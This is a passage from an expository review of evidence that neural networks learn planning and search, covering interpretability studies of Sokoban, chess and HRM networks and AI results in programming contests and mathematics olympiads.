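The researchers ran the causal tests on one network, though they found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks. They don't know how the tested network implements the preference for safety.

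### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level impossible. A network playing Sokoban can therefore benefit from planning before it moves.

The network in these studies follows a 2019 design by Guez and colleagues. It has about 1.3 million parameters and learns by reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and finishing the level and a small penalty for every step. It has no built-in model of the game's rules or search procedure. It has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and carries its activations over to the next move. Guez and colleagues found that it solved more levels when they made it wait before moving, which suggested, but didn't prove, that it was planning.

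In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning: the network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To test the first, they trained probes to read from each square's activations whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. Together, the predicted pushes usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

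Bush and colleagues found evidence of evaluation by watching these paths change. In one level, the network first planned the obvious route, then abandoned it because it was impossible and planned a longer one. Many paths grew at the same time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, which resembles a standard method, bidirectional search. For the third condition, the researchers altered the network's activations and made it follow plans they had chosen. They also found that plans appeared in training at about the same time as the ability to benefit from extra computation.

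Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on harder levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. When they changed the planned direction of a box, it moved as they intended in 49% of cases on average. Some of the failures were cases where the new direction would obviously have trapped the box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the rate was 82.5%. Once they stopped interfering, the network usually replaced a bad plan with a better one.

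They also explained an odd habit. Early in a level, the network sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it began without touching a box, although every step costs it reward. Taufeeque and colleagues hypothesized that it does this to get more computing time before a move it can't undo. Several results support them:

- The plans that the probe read were worse than usual when a circle began, and improved about 60% faster during circles than at comparable times.
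- Making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles.
- When they replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the network followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in 60% of levels or more.
- When they trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty, standing still replaced many of the circles.

Training on a bounded task can produce a network that uses more serial computation when its plan isn't ready, even though no one designed a rule for when to do so.

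Taufeeque and colleagues reported with low confidence that the network doesn't search. They couldn't find a value attached to each plan, or evidence that the network held competing plans at once. The amount of waiting a level required also didn't match the number of positions a conventional search program had to examine.

### How the network builds its plans

A year later, an overlapping group studied the same network in more detail and found that they could now read its plan directly, without probes (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). Each layer stores 32 maps of the board, called channels, for a total of 96. Of these, 59 hold parts of the paths of boxes or of the player. In some channels, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will be pushed right, and in others it means down.

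Erasing what these 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 58%, while erasing what the other 37 channels had stored reduced it by 10.5%. Part of this difference comes from the larger number of path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41%.

The construction of a plan goes roughly like this:

1. The network detects boxes, targets and the player, and marks a few squares next to them as the beginnings of paths.
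2. Small sets of learned weights, applied in the same way at every square, extend each path a little at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They extend paths in a straight line more strongly than round a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights that extend paths carry these negative values back along a path that has run into an obstacle, which erases its last few steps and lets an alternative emerge.
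4. When two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher value survives.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes appeared at first, and then one suppressed the other. When they removed the weights through which the directions compete, both routes remained.

This changes the conclusion of their earlier study. The network holds alternative paths at the same time and chooses between them by the strength of the paths themselves, not by a separate score. It generates partial paths, prunes those that fail and keeps the stronger of those that remain. This is enough to count as domain search, although the network compares stretches of a path, not complete solutions to the level.

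The paper also claims that the network is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues predicted that training on varied cases would favour such systems. The network was trained on 900,000 different levels, which fits that prediction, though nobody has trained the same network on a handful of levels to see whether its plans disappear. The claim that it has an internal objective is more debatable. The training reward penalizes every step, but the path values don't measure length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because a shorter path connects to its target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. One could call this an objective that differs slightly from the reward, or just a procedure that usually gives short routes.

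### HRM's draft answers

Researchers have had less success finding similar structure in HRM, which solves puzzles by repeatedly updating a fast state and a slow state. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) examines what these states contain.

On Sudoku, the slow state holds a draft of the solution. Erasing it lowered the share of correct cells by 6.8 percentage points at the first of the 16 steps and by 26 points at the last. Blocking updates after the start lowered the share by 9.1 points. By about the eighth step, however, the draft was nearly complete and further updates made little difference. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced the slow state with one from another puzzle, the output shifted towards that puzzle's clues.

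This agrees with Jolicoeur-Martineau's view that the slow state is simply the current answer, but the maze results fit that view less well. In mazes, the network found most of the route in its first update, and the fast state held it. Replacing the fast state with one from a different maze at any point from step 4 onwards reduced the rate of valid routes by 43% to 56%. Replacing the slow state had little effect until the final output.

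Probes of HRM's activity could tell with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke one of Sudoku's rules. But when Rodrigues and Kang removed the patterns the probes relied on, HRM's performance fell no more than when they removed random patterns. HRM therefore didn't depend on this information in the form the probes used, so their accuracy doesn't show that it checks the rules and corrects its mistakes.

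Rodrigues and Kang then tried sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. Removing the 50 most active features lowered accuracy on Sudoku by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. HRM's unusual training shortcut, which doesn't trace errors back through earlier steps, doesn't fully explain why the two drops were so similar. When they trained a version without the shortcut, removing features did much more damage, but removing the top 50 again did no more than removing a random 50.

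They conclude that HRM refines a draft while taking the constraints into account, and that this computation is spread widely across its activations. This establishes that HRM computes serially. A network could replace a wrong digit with a better one without comparing the two, and the study found no evidence that HRM holds alternatives as the Sokoban network does, though it doesn't rule this out. The first Sokoban study also found no competing plans, but researchers later found them by looking at individual channels. Dividing up HRM's activations differently might reveal more.

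One of the study's comparisons also suggests that HRM doesn't need separate fast and slow states. A transformer that repeatedly updated a single state solved slightly more Sudokus than HRM did.

### Would these mechanisms accept a new goal?

Training on Sokoban alone produced a part that is reusable in a limited sense. The network takes the positions of the boxes and targets as inputs and uses the same weights to extend a path from any box to any target. This is close to what Wentworth predicted for route finding.

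The mechanism can also work on larger boards if the network is modified. The original network's final stage only fits a ten-by-ten grid, so in their first study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes. The rest of the network could then solve 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of those in training. In their second study, they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, which stabilized longer plans, and the network solved a forty-by-forty level. The network can handle larger boards partly because it applies the same weights at every square.

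But giving the network a new target square leaves the kind of goal unchanged. Its channels stand for pushes up, down, left and right, and the weights between them encode where a box ends up after each push. The network has no input that could represent a change to the rules, such as letting the player pull boxes or requiring the player to keep them off the targets. Leela has no such input either, and its look-ahead uses attention heads that follow the moves of knights, bishops and rooks. None of these experiments tested a changed objective. Cruz suggests trying chess with slightly different rules, which would be a better test of retargetable search than a longer look-ahead in ordinary chess. So far, researchers have found domain search in the Sokoban network, look-ahead that may amount to domain search in Leela, and serial computation in HRM.

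It is also unclear whether any of this machinery was necessary. Erasing the Sokoban network's plans ruins its play, so the network depends on them, but this doesn't rule out that another network might play as well with a large stock of heuristics. Even when a task has a neat algorithm, a network may not learn it. Sandmann and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that language models can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general procedure.

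Nobody has measured how much of Leela's strength in ordinary games comes from look-ahead. The weaker network could solve most of the 900,000 puzzles that Jenner and colleagues started with, which suggests that any extra mechanisms in Leela matter mainly in hard positions. But the weaker network may also look ahead, and they didn't check. A stronger test would compare networks of the same size, with some prevented from forming plans during training, and see whether the others did better mainly on the hard cases.

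These methods also require researchers to know what to look for. In chess and Sokoban, a plan is a list of moves on a board, so researchers could guess which squares would hold it and train a probe for each one. The steps of a mathematical proof or a large program don't have a fixed set of squares, so a researcher who found no plan would have trouble telling whether the network had none or stored it in a form nobody had tested for.

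## The record in competitive programming

A program has no fixed board on which researchers can look for a plan, so the evidence about systems that write programs comes mostly from how people built them and how well they scored. Competitive programming has a long and well-documented record. In a typical contest, people get five to ten problems and about three hours. Each problem describes in prose what a program must do, gives one or two example inputs with their correct outputs, and limits running time and memory. A server runs each submitted program on hidden tests.

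For example, one problem of medium difficulty gives two strings of letters and asks whether someone typing the first could end up with the second by pressing backspace in place of some letters. The strings can be 100,000 letters long, so a program that tried every combination of keypresses would never finish. A good program compares the strings from the end. If the last letters match, it moves on to the next pair. If they don't, it drops two letters from the first string, the one the typist replaced with backspace and the one before it, which the backspace deletes.

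Competitive programming is a bounded task, since the system reads a problem statement and writes a program that a computer can check. But unlike in Sudoku, every problem has a new goal, so a system that searches for contest programs has retargetable search, at least for goals that someone can state as a programming problem with tests.

### A million attempts and a filter

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that relies on a huge number of attempts. The team trained transformers with up to 41 billion parameters on 715 gigabytes of public code, and then on about 13,000 contest problems with human solutions. For each new problem, AlphaCode writes up to a million programs, runs them on the examples in the problem statement, and discards the more than 99% that fail. On roughly one problem in ten, no program passes.

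Thousands of programs may still remain, and Li, Choi and colleagues allowed only ten submissions per problem. So a second network generates extra test inputs, and AlphaCode groups the programs that give the same outputs on them. It then submits one program from each of the largest groups. This works better than picking programs at random, perhaps because correct programs all give the same outputs while wrong ones fail in different ways.

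In ten contests on the website Codeforces, AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3% of participants. On a separate set of problems, the best version solved 21.0% with 1,000 attempts per problem, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. Without the filter, extra attempts didn't help.

AlphaCode is a search system, but much of its search happens outside the network. The network proposes programs, and a loop that people designed runs them and compares the results. This works because the examples in the problem statement let a computer reject most wrong programs without understanding the problem.

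A better network reduces the number of attempts needed. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor built from Gemini Pro, a general language model. The developers trained several versions of Gemini Pro further on contest problems, and another to estimate whether a program is correct. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 recent problems, compared with 25% for the original. With about 100 attempts per problem, it matched the original's performance with a million. Much of the improvement may come from the general starting model, but the contest data were also larger and better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect.

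### OpenAI's specialist at the 2024 olympiad

The next step was to train models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 learned to do this by reinforcement learning, and could also write and run code while working on a problem. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares o1 with o1-ioi, a specialist that OpenAI made from it, and with o3, a later general model.

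OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. Contestants have ten hours over two days to solve six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem consists of subtasks, and on some of them a program can earn points by handling only smaller or simpler inputs. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts.

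To make o1-ioi, the developers continued o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on difficult programming problems. They also designed a procedure for choosing what to submit:

1. The model writes 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It writes other programs that generate random test inputs, and more that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The procedure keeps 256 inputs that at least 75% of the checkers accept.
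3. The procedure runs the candidate programs on these inputs and groups those whose outputs all match.
4. It ranks the groups using a learned estimate of quality, with penalties for failing tests. The developers tuned the penalties on problems from earlier olympiads.
5. It submits programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Fifty randomly chosen submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average, so the procedure added 57 points. When the researchers later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The model had written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the procedure couldn't pick them out. The Tiny Recursive Model had the same problem with mazes.

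El-Kishky and colleagues also simulated Codeforces contests. Codeforces ratings are similar to Elo ratings, and a contestant rated 400 points above another finishes ahead of them about 91% of the time.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without training in long reasoning | 808 |
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the examples | 2092 |
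| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Extra training on programming raised o1's rating by 134 points. Simply rejecting programs that failed the examples added another 285, and the rest of the elaborate procedure added 122.

### How o3 checked its own programs

o3 did better at the olympiad without any of this machinery. In a test on the 2024 problems after the contest, it scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem. The researchers gave it each problem whole, without splitting it into subtasks, and drew 1,024 attempts. They submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation.

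o3 had also learned to do some of the checking itself. When it was hard to tell whether a program was right, o3 often wrote a second program that solved the problem by brute force, trying every possibility. Such a program is far too slow to submit, but it is easy to get right and runs quickly on small inputs. o3 then compared the two programs' outputs. In the example that El-Kishky and colleagues print, it generated random strings of one to four letters, using only *a* and *b*, and checked that both programs gave the same answers. A mismatch would have revealed a mistake before o3 submitted anything.

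This goes further than running the examples in the problem statement. o3 created a new subproblem, writing a slow but reliable program, and used that program to check its answer to the original problem. The fourth premise of the argument about hard instances predicts this kind of behaviour. Retargetable search here no longer depends on a loop written by a person, although the exhaustive search still runs in an ordinary program outside the network.

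El-Kishky and colleagues describe the technique as something o3 discovered. Human contestants commonly test their programs this way, so o3 may have learned it from text before reinforcement learning made it routine. Either way, nobody had to program the procedure into o3.

### Why o3's win isn't a controlled test

El-Kishky and colleagues conclude that large-scale reinforcement learning can replace strategies designed for one domain. Their comparison doesn't show that o3 beat the specialist o1-ioi because it was more general, since o3 had other advantages. OpenAI used much more computing power to train o3 than it had used for o1. The version of o3 tested on the olympiad problems also had newer training data than the version tested on Codeforces, although even the newer data ended before the 2024 contest. And o1-ioi competed live, whereas o3 worked on the problems afterwards.

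o3 was also hardly a newcomer to programming contests. Its reinforcement learning included coding, and the developers followed its progress during training on a set of Codeforces problems, mostly from the second division. They built the harder test only when o3 was doing very well on that set. In this comparison, "general" means that o3 could do many other things as well, not that it had little practice at this one.

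o3's Codeforces rating still involved selection among many attempts. According to an appendix, a learned scoring function ranked 1,162 attempts at each problem, and o3 could submit ten. On one problem, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random submissions would have included one of them about 5% of the time, but the scoring function ranked a correct program first. For seven of the problems that o3 solved, ten random submissions would have succeeded at most 11% of the time.

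A fairer experiment would give both models the same amount of training and vary only the share devoted to programming. It would also try o1-ioi's selection procedure on o3's programs. El-Kishky and colleagues report neither. Their results show that a stronger model could do without most of the procedure people had designed for the contest, but not whether the extra strength came from training on other subjects or from more and better training on code.

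### Better selection for an open model

Engineered selection remained useful after o3. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) built a contest procedure called GenCluster around gpt-oss-120b, a general OpenAI model that anyone can download, without training the model further.

GenCluster's first stages resemble o1-ioi's. The model writes 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks of IOI 2025, and GenCluster groups those that behave identically on 100 test inputs. It then holds a tournament in which each group plays ten matches against randomly chosen groups, represented by the program the model wrote after its longest reasoning. In each match, the same language model reads the two groups' programs and judges which is better. GenCluster ranks the groups by their wins and submits up to 50 programs per problem.

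It scored 446.75 points with 5,000 programs per subtask, just above the gold threshold of 438.3. With only 50 per subtask, it scored 332.27. Samadi and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing from the same 5,000 programs.

| How the submissions were chosen | IOI 2025 score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest groups | 299.87 |
| At random | 300.10 |
| Groups whose outputs were most common | 314.22 |
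| Tournament, random program from each group | 406.49 |
| Tournament, groups ranked by average score | 441.11 |
| Tournament, groups ranked by wins | 446.75 |

Choosing the largest groups, as AlphaCode did, was no better than choosing at random. On very hard problems most programs are wrong, so a group's size is a poor guide to whether its programs are correct. The tournament works better because the model examines the programs. The evaluation is therefore part of the general model's contribution, although people designed the tournament around it.

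The worst method is very similar to the one El-Kishky and colleagues used to choose o3's submissions. The length of the reasoning may be a better sign of quality for o3 than for gpt-oss-120b. o3 may also have written so many good programs that the choice mattered less.

The winning margin was small, and the full procedure was run only once. It also used a lot of compute. Writing the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens, and the tournament took about the same number.

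### A specialist made from general models

Samadi and Ficek belong to a group at the chip company NVIDIA that later specialized the models themselves. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) collected 22,000 programming problems and started from two general language models. The smaller, Nemotron-3-Nano, has 30 billion parameters but uses three billion per token. The larger, Nemotron-3-Ultra, has 550 billion and uses 55 billion per token.

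The smaller model first learned to imitate 1.2 million worked solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another general model. It then went through reinforcement learning on 2,847 problems, with a reward only for programs that got full marks. Its IOI 2025 score with one attempt per subtask rose from 130 points to 280 after imitation, and to 291 after reinforcement learning.

When Ficek and colleagues skipped imitation and began with reinforcement learning, the score rose only from 21.7% of the available points to 24.9% after 30 training steps. Three rounds of imitation had brought it to 46.7%. They point out that the model learns nothing from a problem under their method if all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, which limits how much it can learn from very hard problems. Thirty steps is a short run, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone would never have worked. But in this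 experiment, most of the improvement came from copying a more capable general model.

At test time, both specialists used a procedure called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the procedure submits ten that differ from one another. The contest server returns their subtask scores. In the next round, the model receives several earlier programs and their scores, picks a subtask that still has points available and tries to raise its score on it.

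The smaller specialist scored 360.6 on average after one round and 468.2 after five, above the gold threshold. It had written at most 6,000 programs, compared with GenCluster's 195,000. The larger specialist, which Ficek and colleagues trained only by imitation, started slightly lower but gained more from feedback, rising from 343.9 to 502.0.

These results partly support Drexler's expectation that specialization can save resources. With one attempt, the smaller specialist got 48.5% of the points, more than the 45.5% of the unspecialized Ultra model, which uses about 18 times as many parameters per token. But after a short period of extra training, Ultra got 50.7%. GLM-5.2, a general model that the group had not specially trained, got 66.0%.

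Ficek and colleagues used this information to prepare for IOI 2026. They trained Ultra on GLM-5.2's worked solutions instead of DeepSeek's, which raised its score on the 2025 problems from 50.7% to 59.4%, still below GLM-5.2's own score. They then stored Ultra's parameters less precisely, which lowered the score to 52.8% but let the model write 3.7 times as much text in the same time. For the final round, they increased the number of programs per problem from 200 to 1,000 and added a selection method based on GenCluster's.

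Ficek and colleagues ran this system during the contest in August 2026, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4 out of 600, above the gold threshold of 361.12. The best human contestant scored 498.27 (also reported in People's Daily, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). They believe no AI system had outscored every human on an IOI problem set before.

The organizers did not supervise the run or include it in the official results. The system kept to the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the students, but used up to 760 high-end graphics processors. Some of the contest preparations may have been unnecessary. In five later runs with the standard GenCorrect procedure, the system averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8.

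The system's job was narrow, but its parameters began as those of a general model, and it learned from worked solutions produced by another. Ficek and colleagues tested the finished specialists only on programming contests, so their results don't show how much general ability remained. It may be that a strong general model was needed to produce the solutions but isn't needed to apply what they teach. That would fit Drexler's view, since he is mainly concerned with what the finished service contains. Testing this would require removing the specialist's unrelated abilities and checking whether it still solved the hardest problems.

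### What general models did in 2025 and 2026

Companies have entered general models in the same contests, with varying amounts of help. At IOI 2025, an OpenAI system scored 533.29 points, which would have put it sixth among the contestants. According to Samadi and colleagues, OpenAI did not disclose its method or how much computation it used.

OpenAI gave more detail about its result at the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where teams of three university students have five hours to solve 12 problems. According to Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2025), the company's system solved all 12, one more than the best human team. GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and the experimental model solved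 the last on the ninth submission.

Rohaninejad said that OpenAI had not trained any model specifically for the ICPC and had used no special test-time procedure. The models could compile and test their programs but had no internet access. The entry was still more than a single general model answering once, since one model chose among solutions written by two models. A company can also train extensively on contest problems without training for a particular contest, as OpenAI's work on o3 illustrates.

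Google's entry, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, started ten minutes after the students and solved ten problems, including one that no university team had solved. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, write that the result built directly on the model's gold medal at a mathematics olympiad two months earlier. This is a sign of breadth, though few subjects are closer to competitive programming than mathematics.

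By 2026, general models had overtaken the best human contestants at an even harder contest, the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan. An OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had not been good enough to compete in this division a year earlier.

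*OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (The Decoder, 2026) quotes Borys Minaiev of OpenAI, who described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it that lets it use more computation. The system took about three hours and several failed attempts to solve one of the two hardest problems, and longer to solve the other. On earlier contests, it had usually solved everything in under an hour. A few hard problems therefore took up most of the time, as we would expect if the argument for generality is right, but the available accounts don't explain what the model was doing during those hours.

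The following table lists the main olympiad results. Scores from different years aren't directly comparable, because the problems differ in difficulty.

| System | Contest | Programs written | Score | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | IOI 2024 | 10,000 per subtask | 213 | about 360 |
| o3 | IOI 2024 | 1,024 per problem | 395.64 | about 360 |
| gpt-oss-120b with GenCluster | IOI 2025 | 5,000 per subtask | 446.75 | 438.3 |
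| Smaller NVIDIA specialist | IOI 2025 | up to 1,000 per problem | 468 | 438.3 |
| Larger NVIDIA specialist | IOI 2025 | up to 1,000 per problem | 502 | 438.3 |
| OpenAI's 2025 system | IOI 2025 | undisclosed | 533.29 | 438.3 |
| Larger NVIDIA specialist, contest version | IOI 2026 | up to 1,800 per problem | 535.4 | 361.12 |

OpenAI's system did better on the 2025 olympiad and ICPC problems than two specialists that NVIDIA's researchers trained a year later. On the ICPC problems, the specialists solved an average of 9.4 and 9.6 problems after five rounds. For IOI 2026, Ficek and colleagues compare their system only with human contestants, so their results don't show how a leading general model would have done under the same conditions.

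### Why general models tend to win

These comparisons have a selection problem. AI companies put most of their computing power into general models because those are what they sell. When Google announced the ICPC result, it was already offering subscribers a lighter version of Deep Think (Breuer, 2025, *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the same week as the AtCoder contest. A model that could only win programming contests would have few customers, so companies have little reason to spend as much on one.

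If more training improves both kinds of model, general models will win most contests because they get more of it, even if their other abilities contribute nothing. Ficek and colleagues, for instance, couldn't afford reinforcement learning for their larger specialist. A win by a general model therefore doesn't prove that the hard problems required generality. Broad training may still help, and this may be one reason companies get such good results from it, but the contest record is consistent with either explanation.

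The successes of specialists have a similar problem. Specialists got their language, their knowledge of algorithms and much of their reasoning from general models. It may be possible to build them cheaply only because other developers had already paid to train those general models.

Li, Choi and colleagues ran one small controlled comparison while developing AlphaCode. They trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model, each first on a different kind of data and then on contest problems. They trained another version on contest problems alone. The table shows the percentage of problems each version solved with ten submissions.

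| Earlier training data | 1,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Python code | 5.8 | 15.5 |
| General text, including some code | 9.7 | 21.2 |
| Code in 12 languages | 12.4 | 21.5 |

Training on contest problems alone gave the worst results, so even this narrow task benefited from broader data. When the model could make 100,000 attempts, general text was almost as useful as a large collection of code, perhaps partly because contest problems are written in prose that a model has to understand before it can solve them.

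The data closest to the task still gave the best results, especially with fewer attempts. The poor result for Python code is also hard to interpret, because that version trained on contest solutions only in Python and could submit only Python programs, while the others could also use C++. The best of these models solved barely a fifth of the problems, and AlphaCode mostly solved the easier ones, so the comparison is better evidence of what helps with ordinary contest problems than of what the hardest ones require.

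## The record in mathematics

A program written for a coding contest can pass every hidden test and still give a wrong answer on some other input. Mathematics allows a stricter check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. Researchers have used this check to train systems that only prove theorems. General reasoning models now also solve hard mathematics problems, as do some very small language models trained mostly on mathematics and code.

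### How a proof checker supplies the reward

Most formal provers use Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs. Lean keeps a list of goals, the statements that still need a proof. Someone proving that the sum of two even numbers is even starts with that statement as the only goal. They expand the definition of "even", so the numbers become 2*a* and 2*b*, and the goal becomes finding a whole number *c* with 2*a* + 2*b* = 2*c*. They supply *a* + *b* for *c*, and Lean confirms that the two sides are equal. When no goals remain, a small trusted program called the kernel checks the whole proof.

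In training, the prover proposes steps, Lean rejects the ones that don't follow, and a finished proof is rewarded. Nobody has to write a model solution or grade an attempt, and a persuasive but wrong argument gets no reward. The weakness is that Lean can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the intended problem.

A prover that searches for proof steps takes the goal as an input, so it can be given any goal Lean can express, which covers a large part of mathematics. A step can also replace one goal with several, and the prover then works on each. Wentworth's route finder similarly used the same procedure on each leg of a journey.

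### Two specialists at the 2024 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives secondary-school students six problems worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two specialist systems together solved four of that year's problems. Two prominent mathematicians graded the solutions and gave them 28 points, one below the gold threshold.

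AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry. It combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives consequences from known facts by fixed rules. Geometry proofs often depend on a point or line that the problem never mentions. For the 2024 olympiad's geometry problem, AlphaGeometry 2 added a point that formed a right angle and created many pairs of similar triangles, and it solved the problem 19 seconds after receiving the formal version. This is a very effective form of search within one domain. The system could solve 83% of the olympiad's geometry problems from the previous 25 years.

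AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five students solved. It combines a language model with AlphaZero, the method Jones used for Hex, but its moves are steps in a Lean proof. Google DeepMind first trained a version of its general model Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then spent weeks trying to prove or disprove the translated statements, and each verified proof strengthened its language model for the next attempts. Bad translations did little harm because, as *AlphaProof and the IMO* points out, the developers only needed many problems stated in Lean, whether or not they matched the originals.

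This training wasn't enough for the hardest contest problems, so AlphaProof kept training during the contest, on the problem in front of it:

1. A person translates the contest problem into Lean.
2. AlphaProof generates variants of the problem. Boulay, Moulin and Chai, in a slide presentation on the system, put the number in the hundreds of thousands and list simplifications, generalizations and related lemmas (smaller results that help to prove a larger one).
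3. It tries to prove or disprove the variants, and Lean checks each attempt.
4. Every verified proof adjusts the network's parameters, as in the original training.
5. The adjusted network tries the contest problem again, and the loop continues until it finds a full solution.

Rute (2024), in the Lean community's chat archive, relays examples from Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind. If a problem concerns all numbers, AlphaProof might first try to prove the claim for even numbers, for rational numbers or for numbers below some limit.

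The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on others, while the students had nine hours for all six. Google DeepMind didn't state in the announcement how much computing power the systems used.

Hubinger and colleagues' bit-counting model helps explain why such a wasteful procedure works, since the tuning has to cover only one problem and its close relatives. According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, the tuning applies only to the problem that prompted it. The hardest cases therefore made AlphaProof more specialized. The loop that makes variants and learns from them works on any statement in Lean, but people designed the loop.

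AlphaProof also performed unevenly within mathematics. It failed on both combinatorics problems, which involve arrangements and counting. Nature Asia (2025) reports that when the method was published in *Nature* in November 2025, the researchers acknowledged limitations on other types of difficult problems.

### Lean provers since 2024

Later provers do much better on contests. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that on the 2025 Putnam, a 12-problem contest for university students, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 problems, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems. It combines a language model trained for proof search with Monte Carlo tree search and a separate part that reasons in ordinary language.

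People have since used several of these systems on research problems, often alongside a general model. Many of these problems come from a website that collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced an argument for Erdős problem 728, and Aristotle turned it into a complete Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes 728 as the first Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature, as far as a search could establish.

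The specialist can contribute ideas as well as transcribe the general model's. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle formalized. The researchers noticed only afterwards that a construction in ChatGPT's draft, which was supposed to send different inputs to different outputs, didn't do so. They were puzzled, because Lean had accepted the finished proof. When they translated the Lean version back into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty construction with one that worked.

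That repair took some mathematical invention. Aristotle still has limits on long projects. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), researchers gave it two papers on Erdős problems to formalize, and it failed on both after tens of hours. Their own system proved all seven target theorems, in Lean files of about 4,000 to 14,600 lines.

### General models at the 2025 olympiad

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six IMO problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contest's time limits. Willison considered Google's result much more impressive than its 2024 result, because a single model had done the work and nobody had translated the problems for it.

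The two results had different graders. IMO coordinators graded and certified Google's solutions, according to Google DeepMind (2025). OpenAI didn't enter officially. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the company tested its own model on the problems, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that former IMO medalists graded the proofs.

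OpenAI claimed that its model was not specific to the IMO and used only general-purpose techniques. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls this the most impressive thing about the result. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that Google's approach was "a bit different". Press reports, such as the South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI's AI models win milestone gold International Mathematical Olympiad*, describe both companies' models as general-purpose reasoning models. As with o3 in programming, a general model can still have had a great deal of practice on olympiad mathematics.

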